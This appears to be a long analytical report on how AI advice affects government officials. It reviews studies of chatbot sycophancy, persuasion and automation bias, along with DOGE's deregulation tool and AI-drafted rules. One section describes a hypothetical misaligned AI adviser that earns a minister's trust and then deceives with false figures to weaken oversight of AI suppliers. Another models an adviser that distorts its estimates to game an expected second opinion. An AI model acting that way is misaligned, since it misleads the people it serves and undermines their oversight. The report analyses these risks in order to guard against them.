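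### Whether agreeable advice changes choices

People often fear that an agreeable chatbot will push its users further in the direction they already lean. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with 1,510 US adults. Each participant faced ten of thirty decisions, ranging from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. One was how strongly to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then, at random, they decided straight away, talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

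The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet talking to it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect, 82.3% expected the gap to widen. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supportive considerations rose to 77%, and the gap was about the same as with no chat.

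Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learned something from the conversations and discounted the flattery they had come to expect. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate, which supports this explanation. The result is reassuring for anyone who fears that chatbots will make ministers more extreme, but it is less reassuring about their independence. Two ministers who start with opposite views on childcare and end up closer together may both have learned something, or both may have moved towards the model's usual position. Without a correct answer to compare their views against, an observer cannot tell which happened.

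In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a specific recommendation reaches the final decision. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI recommendations, one aggressive and the other cautious, and could revise their choice. Two OpenAI models had produced the recommendations from identical information.

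In a spring 2024 experiment, about 81% of participants revised their portfolios after receiving AI advice, and roughly 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into their final choices. Adding a short rationale had no detectable effect. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve their return for a given level of risk. The models are now old, though the way people combine advice with their own judgment has probably changed less. If ministers behave similarly, a ministry's choice of software supplier could affect its policies even when nobody follows a recommendation in full.

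In another experiment, advice that people found convincing had no detectable effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT, another participant or nobody. They rated the AI advice as more convincing, more trustworthy and more sycophantic than the human advice. The AI was also more sycophantic in the chat logs, affirming people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

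Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, though the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But where advisers suggested an amount, the AI and human suggestions were almost the same, at about £36. When the researchers asked the model directly what it would give, its answer was the full £97 all twenty times. In conversation, its advice seems to have adapted to the people receiving it, leaving little difference between AI and human advice that could affect their decisions.

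How convincing people find advice is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them. Their prior views may matter more. Most people have some idea of how generous they want to be, but few have firm views on eleven pension products. A minister with a manifesto promise on childcare may be more like the donors on that issue, but more like the pension savers when deciding on an unfamiliar technical standard.

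### Chatbots that try to persuade

The effects can be larger when someone instructs a model to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

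The instructions and training that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is awkward for governments, because a conscientious official would ask for a briefing full of facts. The official may check two or three of the claims and accept another twenty without checking them.

Effects on voting preferences are smaller. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a study in Nature in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect".

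Chatbots also beat skilled people at persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Their replies averaged 294 words against the debaters' 54, and came almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had coaching. The AI advantage therefore seems to come mainly from the amount of information, and a minister who limits advisers to one page may remove much of that advantage.

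Most of these experiments measured opinions, but signing an order is an action. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI made UK adults more likely to sign a real petition, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. It might therefore be easier for an AI adviser to get a sympathetic minister to act than to persuade a sceptical one.

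AI persuasion looks much weaker in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered US voters a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

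The covert version had few opportunities to mention the policy, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention. The lack of opportunities would protect a minister less than an ordinary voter, because a minister working on childcare may ask about it every day. But ministers also have civil servants, party colleagues and opponents who argue back.

None of these experiments tested ministers, legislators or caseworkers making official decisions. *GenAI*, a forthcoming paper, describes an experiment on whether Italian policymakers value AI-written summaries of research, but it does not test whether the summaries change their decisions. Anyone applying these results to government still has to guess how much experience, staff and political pressure would alter them.

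### The misaligned adviser with a good record

Some people who work on AI safety worry that a misaligned AI system could win a decision-maker's trust gradually, through years of good advice, rather than in one persuasive conversation. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, whether because training went wrong or because someone tampered with it. Suppose such a system advises a busy minister. For two years its advice is excellent. It spots an error in the childcare budget, predicts which hospital project will run late, and proves right the one time the minister ignores it. Then it recommends abolishing a small office that audits the government's AI suppliers, and supports this with false figures.

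A minister who has received five hundred recommendations from an AI system has no more reason to doubt the next one than the others. They could ask their staff, but the staff use the same system. An outside report might help, unless the people who wrote it also relied on the system. A minister who checks everything will also work more slowly than colleagues who do not, and so will face pressure to stop. But the minister has to be alert every time, because accepting even one or two misleading recommendations can lead to a bad decision.

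The argument does not assume the AI is unusually eloquent, so ten-minute conversations with strangers provide little evidence about whether it is right. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people used the chatbot for only four weeks before the persuasion began, and their average trust in it rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. These conditions are very different from two years of good advice on matters the minister cares about.

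Ministers already manage advisers with agendas of their own. Military experts may exaggerate threats, and economists may overrate their own models, but ministers learn to discount such advice or ask a rival, and democracies have survived. This is reassuring if AI systems resemble today's specialists, but less so if one system advises the whole cabinet, the opposition and the auditors, because no human adviser has had that reach. Ministers also judge human advisers partly by their incentives, which are harder to work out for an AI system.

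Another reply is that "persuasion" is the wrong word. If the system has better judgment than the minister, the minister will defer to it because it is competent, without being manipulated. That seems right, and it means that training ministers to recognise rhetorical tricks would achieve little. Governments would instead need good evidence that the system is trustworthy before relying on it.

Competing AI systems might expose the lie if the minister consults them and they neither share the fault nor cooperate with the first system. But a minister who sees two very capable systems disagree about a technical question may be unable to tell which is right, and may side with the one that has been useful before. Some people expect developers to restrict what their models say on the most sensitive subjects. This helps only if developers can control their models reliably, and the argument starts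 from a case in which they could not.

The disagreement is largely about how capable the systems will be and how much ministers will delegate to them. People who picture a good technical specialist tend to find the worry exaggerated, while those who picture a system that outperforms the minister's entire staff and summarises everything the minister reads tend to find it plausible.

### Changing the advice itself

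Officials can reduce some of these effects by changing how they ask for advice. The childcare team could request the best case for each of several opposed schemes, including one the minister is known to dislike, instead of a single ranking. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people moved further from their initial leaning when a larger share of the chatbot's arguments opposed it, though this was a correlation. German federal guidelines recommend trying several prompts for the same question, and AlgorithmWatch supports this. The team could ask once on behalf of a supporter of free hours and once on behalf of an opponent. If the two answers assess the evidence differently, the minister should not rely on either.

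*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* suggests that people use models to question their own interpretations and identify possible biases. An official might write an analysis first and then ask a model what the analysis overlooked. The official then has their own view to compare with the model's answer, though the model may miss an option that the official also missed.

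Stated uncertainty is of limited help. In AlgorithmWatch's test, the chatbot reported medium confidence in two opposite conclusions, so the label gave the reader no warning. It would be more useful to state what the ranking depends on, for example that free hours rank first only if at least half of eligible parents use them. The minister can then ask someone to check that number.

A second, independent source is the most obvious remedy, but an adviser who expects it can compensate. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, analyse this mathematically. In their model, a person's final estimate is a weighted average:

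final estimate = (*m* + *a* × adviser's figure + *b* × second source's figure) / (1 + *a* + *b*)

Here *m* is the person's own first estimate, and *a* and *b* are how much they trust each source relative to themselves. Suppose a minister trusts their own estimate, an adviser's and a second chatbot's equally, and both the minister and the second chatbot estimate that a scheme will cost £100 million. An adviser who wants the minister to settle on £130 million can say £190 million, because the average of 100, 190 and 100 is 130. If the minister skips the second opinion, they will settle on £145 million, which is more than the adviser wanted.

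In the model, the adviser can hit its target exactly if the minister never checks its advice, or always checks it with a source whose answer the adviser can predict. It has most difficulty when it does not know whether the minister will check. A routine second opinion from a popular chatbot may therefore offer less protection than occasional checks, or than a source the adviser cannot easily imitate. The model assumes the minister accepts each figure without question. A real minister might well ask why one estimate is almost twice the other, and that conversation could be more useful than averaging the two.

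Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting game in which 69 people made predictions about municipal tasks. When participants saw advice from two AI sources, they gave weight to both and kept about a third of the weight on their own first judgment, much as in the example. The sample was small and the participants were not city managers, but the result suggests that people use a second source when they have one.

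Developers can change a chatbot's advice to all its users at once. Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot much more sycophantic by altering its standing instructions, which users do not normally see. They also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. Sycophancy showed no significant upward trend since 2024. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, so developers might be able to make models disagree more readily without losing many customers.

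A government that buys a chatbot for its staff could write some of these instructions itself. It could require the tool to include an option the user did not ask about, or to assess evidence without being given the name of the minister who will read the answer. These instructions would not apply to a chatbot that a minister uses at home to structure their thoughts.

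## Cheap advice and the capacity to check it

Most of these remedies give officials more to read. A team that asks for the best case for each of four childcare schemes may have four briefings within a minute, and someone then has to check forty claims instead of ten. When people wrote the briefings, writing one usually took longer than checking it, so an office rarely received much more advice than it could examine. AI has made briefings much faster to write, but a person still needs time to check them properly.

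US agencies must give written reasons for their rules, and this used to slow them down as well. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, writing those reasons could be complicated and time-consuming, but language models produce such prose quickly, even on technical subjects. Readers can therefore no longer take a forty-page justification as fair evidence that somebody spent weeks on the problem.

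### What 150 hours of review can catch

Suppose five officials in the benefits office have a total of 150 hours a week for review. A proper check takes 20 minutes and involves opening the file, comparing the records and perhaps phoning the claimant, so they can do 450 a week. The system produces 3,000 recommendations, of which 150, or 5%, are wrong. Proper checks catch 80% of the errors in the files they examine.

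If the officials pick 450 files at random, they cover 15% of the recommendations and stop 18 of the 150 errors. The other 132 take effect. If they instead spent three minutes on every file, they would only have to catch 12% of the errors to do equally well. Three minutes might be enough to spot a wrong date of birth, but probably not to discover that the "earnings" were back pay. Checking every file would also let the office claim that an official had reviewed every case.

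With random checks, the officials spend 8 hours and 20 minutes for each error they catch. If the system improved until only 1% of its recommendations were wrong, that would rise to almost 42 hours, because they would have to examine 125 files to catch each error. Claimants would be much better off, since about 26 errors a week would get through instead of 132. But a manager looking for savings might well question whether the checks were still worth the time.

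### The DOGE tool for repealing regulations

The US government has planned for much larger volumes. In July 2025, the Washington Post obtained a presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, about an AI tool for finding regulations to repeal. According to the extract in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, the tool would analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and pick out roughly 100,000 to cut, mostly automatically, with some staff feedback. DOGE wanted to finish by January 2026.

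The case for a tool like this is reasonable, since obsolete rules pile up when nobody has time to reread them. In *AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders accept that AI is well suited to such work and mention that people in Ireland have cleared out old laws by hand. They object that the tool's backers wanted deregulation rather than a neutral cleanup.

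The Department of Housing and Urban Development's instructions for staff, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), describe how people review the software's recommendations in a spreadsheet with one row for each section of a regulation. The software reports whether a statute requires the section, and policy staff agree, disagree or exclude the section from the exercise. Deletion is "the default case". Reviewers should write three or four sentences on why a section is essential if they want to keep it against the software's recommendation, but only about one sentence if they want to delete a section that the software would keep. They write nothing if they accept both the recommendation and its reasoning.

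If writing a few sentences to justify keeping a section takes ten minutes, a reviewer who wants to keep 300 sections needs 50 hours more than a colleague who agrees to delete them. Some of the tool's criteria also go beyond law, such as whether a rule's costs "appear to outweigh public benefits". The slides nevertheless said that agency teams would make all the decisions while spending 93% less time on each section.

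DOGE says HUD completed decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks. At 20 minutes each, that is 361 hours, or about two weeks' work for six people each reviewing 30 hours a week. Twenty minutes seems short for establishing whether any statute requires a rule and who depends on it. The software also made legal mistakes, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*.

FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a person familiar with the HUD documents as saying it was unclear whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule based on the tool's advice. HUD's inventory of AI uses does not list the tool, and HUD's press office did not answer FedScoop's questions. In July 2026, The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* reported that the White House office that reviews regulations aimed to eliminate 702 rules by the end of the fiscal year. That is far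 below 100,000, but the figures may count different things, since one rule can contain many sections.

In 2025, DOGE staff also asked ChatGPT to judge whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities fell under the diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate. They asked it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, which left a reviewer almost nothing to check. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) notes that this came out through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants.

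### Drafting rules at the Department of Transportation

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that Gregory Zerzan, the Department of Transportation's general counsel, had told colleagues that Google's Gemini model should produce a draft rule in no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

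At a demonstration the month before, a presenter had told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. When the presenter entered a topic from the audience, Gemini produced something that resembled a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the rule was missing. Another left thinking that the staff's future job would be to "proofread this machine product".

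Proofreading works well for finding wrong citations but poorly for finding hazards that the draft never mentions. This matters for a department whose rules cover gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys, so it had fewer people to check the drafts.

An article in Tech Policy Press argued that under this plan the models were "set to do the deciding". That overstates their legal role, because officials still have to issue the rule, but it may be nearly true in practice if those officials have only an afternoon to read 200 pages. ProPublica learned of one rule that the department had drafted with AI for the Federal Aviation Administration. The department had not published it, so outsiders could not judge the draft or how well it had been checked.

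### Sorting public comments

Governments have used software to sort public comments for years, with less controversy. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, said on a panel covered by Government Executive that contractors used to photocopy comments, clip them and sort the pieces into categories. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now analyses comments with generative AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. DOGE's slides for HUD went further, describing a process in which software would group comments by argument, lawyers would select the arguments that belonged in the final rule, and the software would email a draft of that rule within minutes.

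When software sorts public comments on a proposed rule into groups, an official can check a group by reading some of its comments, but an argument missing from every group is much harder to notice. If 100 of 100,000 comments point out the same dangerous flaw, an official who reads 300 comments at random has about a 74% chance of seeing none of those 100. US agencies must respond to significant comments even when few people make them, so a court may strike down the rule if the agency misses one.

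Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who spoke on the same panel, worried that officials could deliberately leave comments out by telling the software to ignore any that mention race or gender. Reading a random sample of the comments would expose this more easily, because there would probably be many such comments, but only if the person reading them wanted to find out whether any had been ignored.

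### The Chancellor Trap

An official who relies on a summary that omits an argument may still feel well informed. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) builds a broader theory of government on this problem. The theory is a principal-agent model, which economists use to analyse situations where someone relies on another party whose actions they cannot fully observe. Niu describes it in words rather than equations.

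In the model, a ruler or official has the formal right to decide but little time. An intermediary, which may be a person or an AI system, selects the evidence and drafts the response. To check a draft, the official has to reconstruct the record behind it, which takes far more effort than approving it. An official who overrides the intermediary and turns out to be wrong also takes all the blame. Approving is therefore the sensible choice for almost every draft, and control gradually moves to the intermediary without any change in the law, even if the intermediary does not want power.

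Niu illustrates the theory with examples from three Chinese dynasties. At the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. Niu compares the frightened officials to chatbots that learn to please their users. Under the Tang, eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor came to control which reports reached him first, and Niu compares them to software that retrieves only the documents closest to a query. Ming emperors had secretaries attach a proposed reply to each document, and usually approved it. Niu compares these replies to AI-written drafts.

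Part of the theory concerns failures that the public never sees. Suppose the benefits software confuses people who share a name, and wrongly stops 100 payments a year. In a slow office, complaints pile up until a newspaper or a member of parliament notices. In an efficient one, the software sends each complainant an apology and restores the money the same day. This is better for those claimants, but each case closes separately, nobody looks for the common cause, and people who do not complain get nothing. The efficient office makes as many mistakes as the slow one, but they don't appear in its public record.

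Niu looked for this pattern in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. When a country's score for online government services rose, the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of AI failures, was less likely to list any incident there the following year. A rise of 0.1 in the score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. The estimate is imprecise, and another method gave a somewhat clearer result but used only six countries. The score had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per person.

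This is weak evidence for the model. A score for online services does not measure how much officials rely on AI advice, and the database includes failures by private companies. Niu concedes that countries with better digital services may simply be safer.

The history shows that the mechanism is possible but not how common it is, because Niu chose each of the three dynasties to isolate one part of it. Chinese emperors also had no free press, independent courts or opposition parties to tell them what their secretaries had left out. Two modern cases are closer comparisons. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, and the Dutch tax authority used a risk algorithm that helped brand innocent families as fraudsters. Both countries had advanced digital administrations, and the harm still built up for years, but official inquiries eventually exposed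 it.

Niu proposes that AI systems log the documents they retrieved but left out, and that each initial output come with a written counter-argument. Both would make omissions easier to find. They would also give officials more to read, and those in the benefits office already have 2,550 files a week that they cannot check.

### Losing the skill to check

The calculation for the benefits office assumes that officials catch 80% of the errors in the files they examine, but that rate may fall over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own social psychology research, in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on those that supported deliberation. When a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

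These people may still have known how to spot the errors but stopped looking. A warning might restore their attention, whereas a lost skill could take months of practice to recover. An agency could find out which problem it has by taking the system away for a week and testing its staff on old cases. The Canadian government's advice to have experts occasionally do an AI agent's work by hand would serve a similar purpose.

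New recruits may be a greater worry than experienced staff. Some rule writers at the Department of Transportation have decades of experience, much of it presumably gained by drafting rules. A recruit who has only corrected Gemini's drafts has had less practice working out what a rule needs to cover. Good evidence on this would take years to collect, and meanwhile some of the people who could teach recruits are leaving. A speaker at an event covered by Government Executive (2025) described "more of an exodus, to put it mildly, than an inflow".

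A manager who tracks the number of errors found could also easily mistake a decline in officials' skill for an improvement in the software. If the officials in the benefits office came to catch only 50% of the errors in front of them, they would stop about 11 a week instead of 18.

### Sampling, sorting by stakes and AI checkers

Random checks are more useful than the 18 stopped errors suggest, because they also reveal how often the system is wrong. If officials find errors in 4% of the files they check, they would probably find about 100 more in the other 2,550. A manager who learns this before the payments stop can hold back the whole batch. If nobody has the authority or the will to do that, the checks protect only the claimants whose files were sampled. A 15% sample can also miss a rare fault entirely, and has about a 61% chance of doing so if the fault affects three of the 3,000 files.

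The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) says that sampling may be sufficient review for repetitive work, such as using AI to read scanned text. It also expects a reviewer to be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." A reviewer who sampled a batch of scanned forms could reasonably say this, but an official who had seen 15% of the files could hardly say it about 3,000 people's benefits.

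Oregon also requires more detailed review for higher-risk uses, and sorting recommendations by risk would help the benefits office too. Suppose 300 of the recommendations would stop a payment, while the rest would only ask claimants for a document. The officials could check all 300 in 100 hours and use the other 50 hours for random checks of the rest. If errors are equally common in both groups, the officials would still catch 18 in total. But 12 of those would be recommendations to stop a payment wrongly, compared with about two if the officials had chosen every file at random.

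This works only while the serious cases remain few and someone can recognise them. With 1,000 recommendations to stop payments, the officials could check fewer than half. Serious cases can also be hard to recognise in a regulation, where protections in a dozen other places may depend on a dull section of definitions.

The office could instead have another AI system check all 3,000 recommendations and send the doubtful ones to officials. Suppose this checker flags 80% of the first system's errors that it would not make itself, and also flags 10% of the correct recommendations. The officials examine every flagged file, then use any remaining time for random checks of the others.

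| Share of errors that both systems make | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Errors officials stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 285 | 96 |
| Half | 60 | 285 | 51 |
| All | 0 | 285 | 7 |

If the systems make different errors, the officials stop more than five times as many errors as they would with random checks alone. If both systems make the same errors, the officials do worse than they would without a checker, because they spend 95 hours on false alarms. The officials cannot tell from the flags alone which case they are in, but they could find out by randomly checking unflagged files. If the systems share errors, the officials would keep finding errors in files that the checker had passed.

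Buying the checker from a different company may help when the first system misreads a rule, but it does not help when the tax record is wrong, because both systems read the same record and may make the same mistake. Someone has to get information from another source, such as the claimant or the employer. DOGE's plan for HUD had a similar weakness, because the output of one step fed the next. If the software wrongly labeled a section as not required by statute, the draft repeal could repeat the mistake. Members of the public might point it out, but the same suite of software would sort their comments.

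Some officials expect people to become even less involved in individual cases. Justin Ubert, a division chief at the Federal Transit Administration, predicted at an event in January 2026 that humans would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". The benefits office could instead limit its system to 450 recommendations a week. It would miss some undeclared earnings that the system could have found, but officials could properly check every recommendation before a payment stopped.

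## Whether officials notice wrong recommendations

The benefits office calculation assumed that officials catch 80% of the errors in the files they check. In experiments, the share caught depends heavily on the kind of error. People catch most typing mistakes in a suggestion they believe comes from AI, but in one large study they caught fewer than a third of the mistakes about how a rule applies. The results are also mixed on whether people trust automated advice too much or too little.

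### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission and errors of omission. A caseworker makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, for example by stopping a claimant's payments over undeclared income when a letter in the file shows that the money was back pay. In an error of omission, the caseworker misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the software looks only for overpayments, a caseworker who sees no flag may close a file without noticing that the claimant qualifies for a disability supplement.

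Researchers test for errors of commission by giving people deliberately wrong advice, along with enough evidence to see that it is wrong, and counting how many follow it. They test for errors of omission by planting a problem that the system does not flag and counting how many people miss it. Both tests need a comparison group that works without the system, because people also make mistakes unaided. If 30% of people miss the disability supplement on their own and 50% miss it when they use the software, the software raises the miss rate by 20 percentage points.

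Researchers found both forms in settings such as aviation, with systems that did not use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also cites studies that found automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. Most of the experiments closest to government work test only for commission. This gap is serious because a claimant who never hears about a supplement is unlikely to appeal.

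### A score against a written evaluation

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. Dutch school boards can include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens sometimes make such decisions.

For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The instructions described the score as 95% accurate. Half the participants read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the score, and half that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, and sometimes had the best one. Anyone who let that teacher go was therefore following the score despite contrary evidence in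 the same table.

In the first experiment, with 605 citizens in February 2020, 11.5% followed the algorithm's score and 11.9% followed the consultants' score. About four in five instead let go of the teacher with the worst written evaluation. In the second experiment, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more than they follow a human expert, and reported no automation bias. About one participant in nine followed a score that contradicted the written evidence, whether the score came from an algorithm or an expert. The task had no correct answer, so it is unclear whether these participants were wrong. Someone who believes that a score is 95% accurate has a decent reason to prefer it to one officer's opinion. The experiments therefore show which source people trust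 when two disagree, which is only part of noticing an error.

The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits what one already believes. Participants saw either a typical Dutch surname for the lowest-scoring teacher or El Amrani, a surname common among Dutch people with a Moroccan background, who often face negative stereotypes. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% let the teacher go when her surname was El Amrani, compared with 8.6% when it was typically Dutch.

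This is fairly weak evidence, since it compares about 47 people with about 35. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction. Most of the difference also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score, for whom the figures were 12.9% and 6.2%. For those who thought an algorithm had produced it, they were 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, so they concluded that people follow both kinds of advice selectively. A more cautious conclusion is that the experiment provides little evidence about algorithms in particular.

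### Civil servants after a scandal

The third experiment, in February 2021, gave the same task to 1,345 Dutch civil servants. Only 4.8% followed the algorithm's score, compared with 8.6% for the consultants' score. Civil servants of Dutch descent were less likely to let the lowest-scoring teacher go when her name was El Amrani (5.0%) than when she had a typical Dutch name (8.3%), the reverse of the result among citizens.

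The Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's algorithm had used nationality to help select families for fraud checks. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to algorithmic error and discrimination. A third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance.

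That comparison supports the explanation for the distrust of the algorithm, but it doesn't address the result for the teacher's name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also considered whether professional training had reduced civil servants' prejudice, or whether civil servants were answering to look fair, especially as a government-linked panel had invited them. They found the scandal a more plausible explanation. But they did not test civil servants before the scandal, so they could not separate its effect from the effect of being a civil servant. They also could not tell how long any extra alertness would last.

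### Risk scores for judges

The evidence for selective adherence is somewhat stronger in criminal justice. In experiments that Green and Chen published in 2019, members of the public read about arrests and predicted whether the defendants would reoffend. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's summary, participants followed a risk score more closely when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one. In Kentucky court records, Stevenson found that judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black ones. But Green and Chen did not show participants information that contradicted the score, so their experiments provide little evidence about automation bias.

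A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a risk score improved a judge's decisions on whether to require cash bail, money an arrested person must deposit to be released before trial. A fixed formula calculates the score from age and criminal history, and the score leads to a recommendation for or against cash bail. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the score in each case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

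Nobody can observe what a person who received cash bail would have done without it, but randomly assigning whether the judge sees the score still makes it possible to compare the number of mistakes. Suppose each group contains 1,000 arrested people, of whom an unknown number, *W*, would stay out of trouble if released without bail. When the judge does not see the score, suppose 600 of the *W* people and 100 others go free without bail. The judge's mistakes are the 100 wrong releases plus the *W* − 600 people who received bail needlessly, for a total of *W* − 500. When the judge sees the score, suppose the figures are 620 and 110, for a total of *W* − 510 mistakes. Because random assignment makes *W* about the same in both groups, the score has prevented about ten mistakes, whatever *W* is.

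In the trial, the score affected the judge's decisions but made no detectable difference to the error rate. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it and in about 25% after seeing it. In most disagreements, the recommendation was cash bail and the judge did not impose it. Seeing the score did not detectably improve the judge's choice of which recommendations to reject.

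Still, the judge probably did some good by sometimes disagreeing with the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the score in every case would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. They also found that a large language model would have decided less accurately than the judge, though models have improved a lot since 2024.

The team presented these results as an illustration of its method, not as the trial's final findings. But they fit the wider evidence. Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026) summarises that evidence as showing "at most modest effects" of AI aids on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Researchers have since run a second randomised trial of the score in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from that trial to assess and improve the score itself.

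### Which errors people catch

Bail decisions are a poor test of whether people notice errors, because a judge cannot know at the time whether a prediction will turn out to be wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known correct answers. The researchers asked 2,784 people in an online experiment to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work.

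Participants caught 82% of the figures with a slip such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong part of the table, such as the previous year. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. There were only ten tables, so these percentages may partly reflect how confusing particular tables were.

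A caseworker's errors probably vary in the same way. A wrong date of birth resembles the swapped digits, while misjudging whether two years of back pay counts as current income resembles the 31% group. Officials may therefore be most likely to miss the errors that most need their judgment. If so, the assumed 80% catch rate at the benefits office is reasonable for slips but much too high for mistakes about the law.

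Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors. Bengio and colleagues reasonably cite this as evidence of automation bias, but overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68% in the second group and 66% in the first, because the extra work also made participants less likely to mark correct figures as wrong.

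In the benefits office, a missed error would do more harm than a needless objection, because it can leave a claimant unable to pay the rent, while the objection takes a caseworker only a few minutes. Reviewers at the US housing department had to do similar extra work when they wanted to keep a regulation. Such work could do more harm to the people an office serves even if the office's overall accuracy stayed the same.

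A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was so small. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical participants missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but also objected more often to correct figures. Fewer than half of the participants had answered the questions about attitudes. The researchers also could not assign scepticism at random, so something else, such as general carefulness, may partly explain the difference.

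### Army cadets and the public

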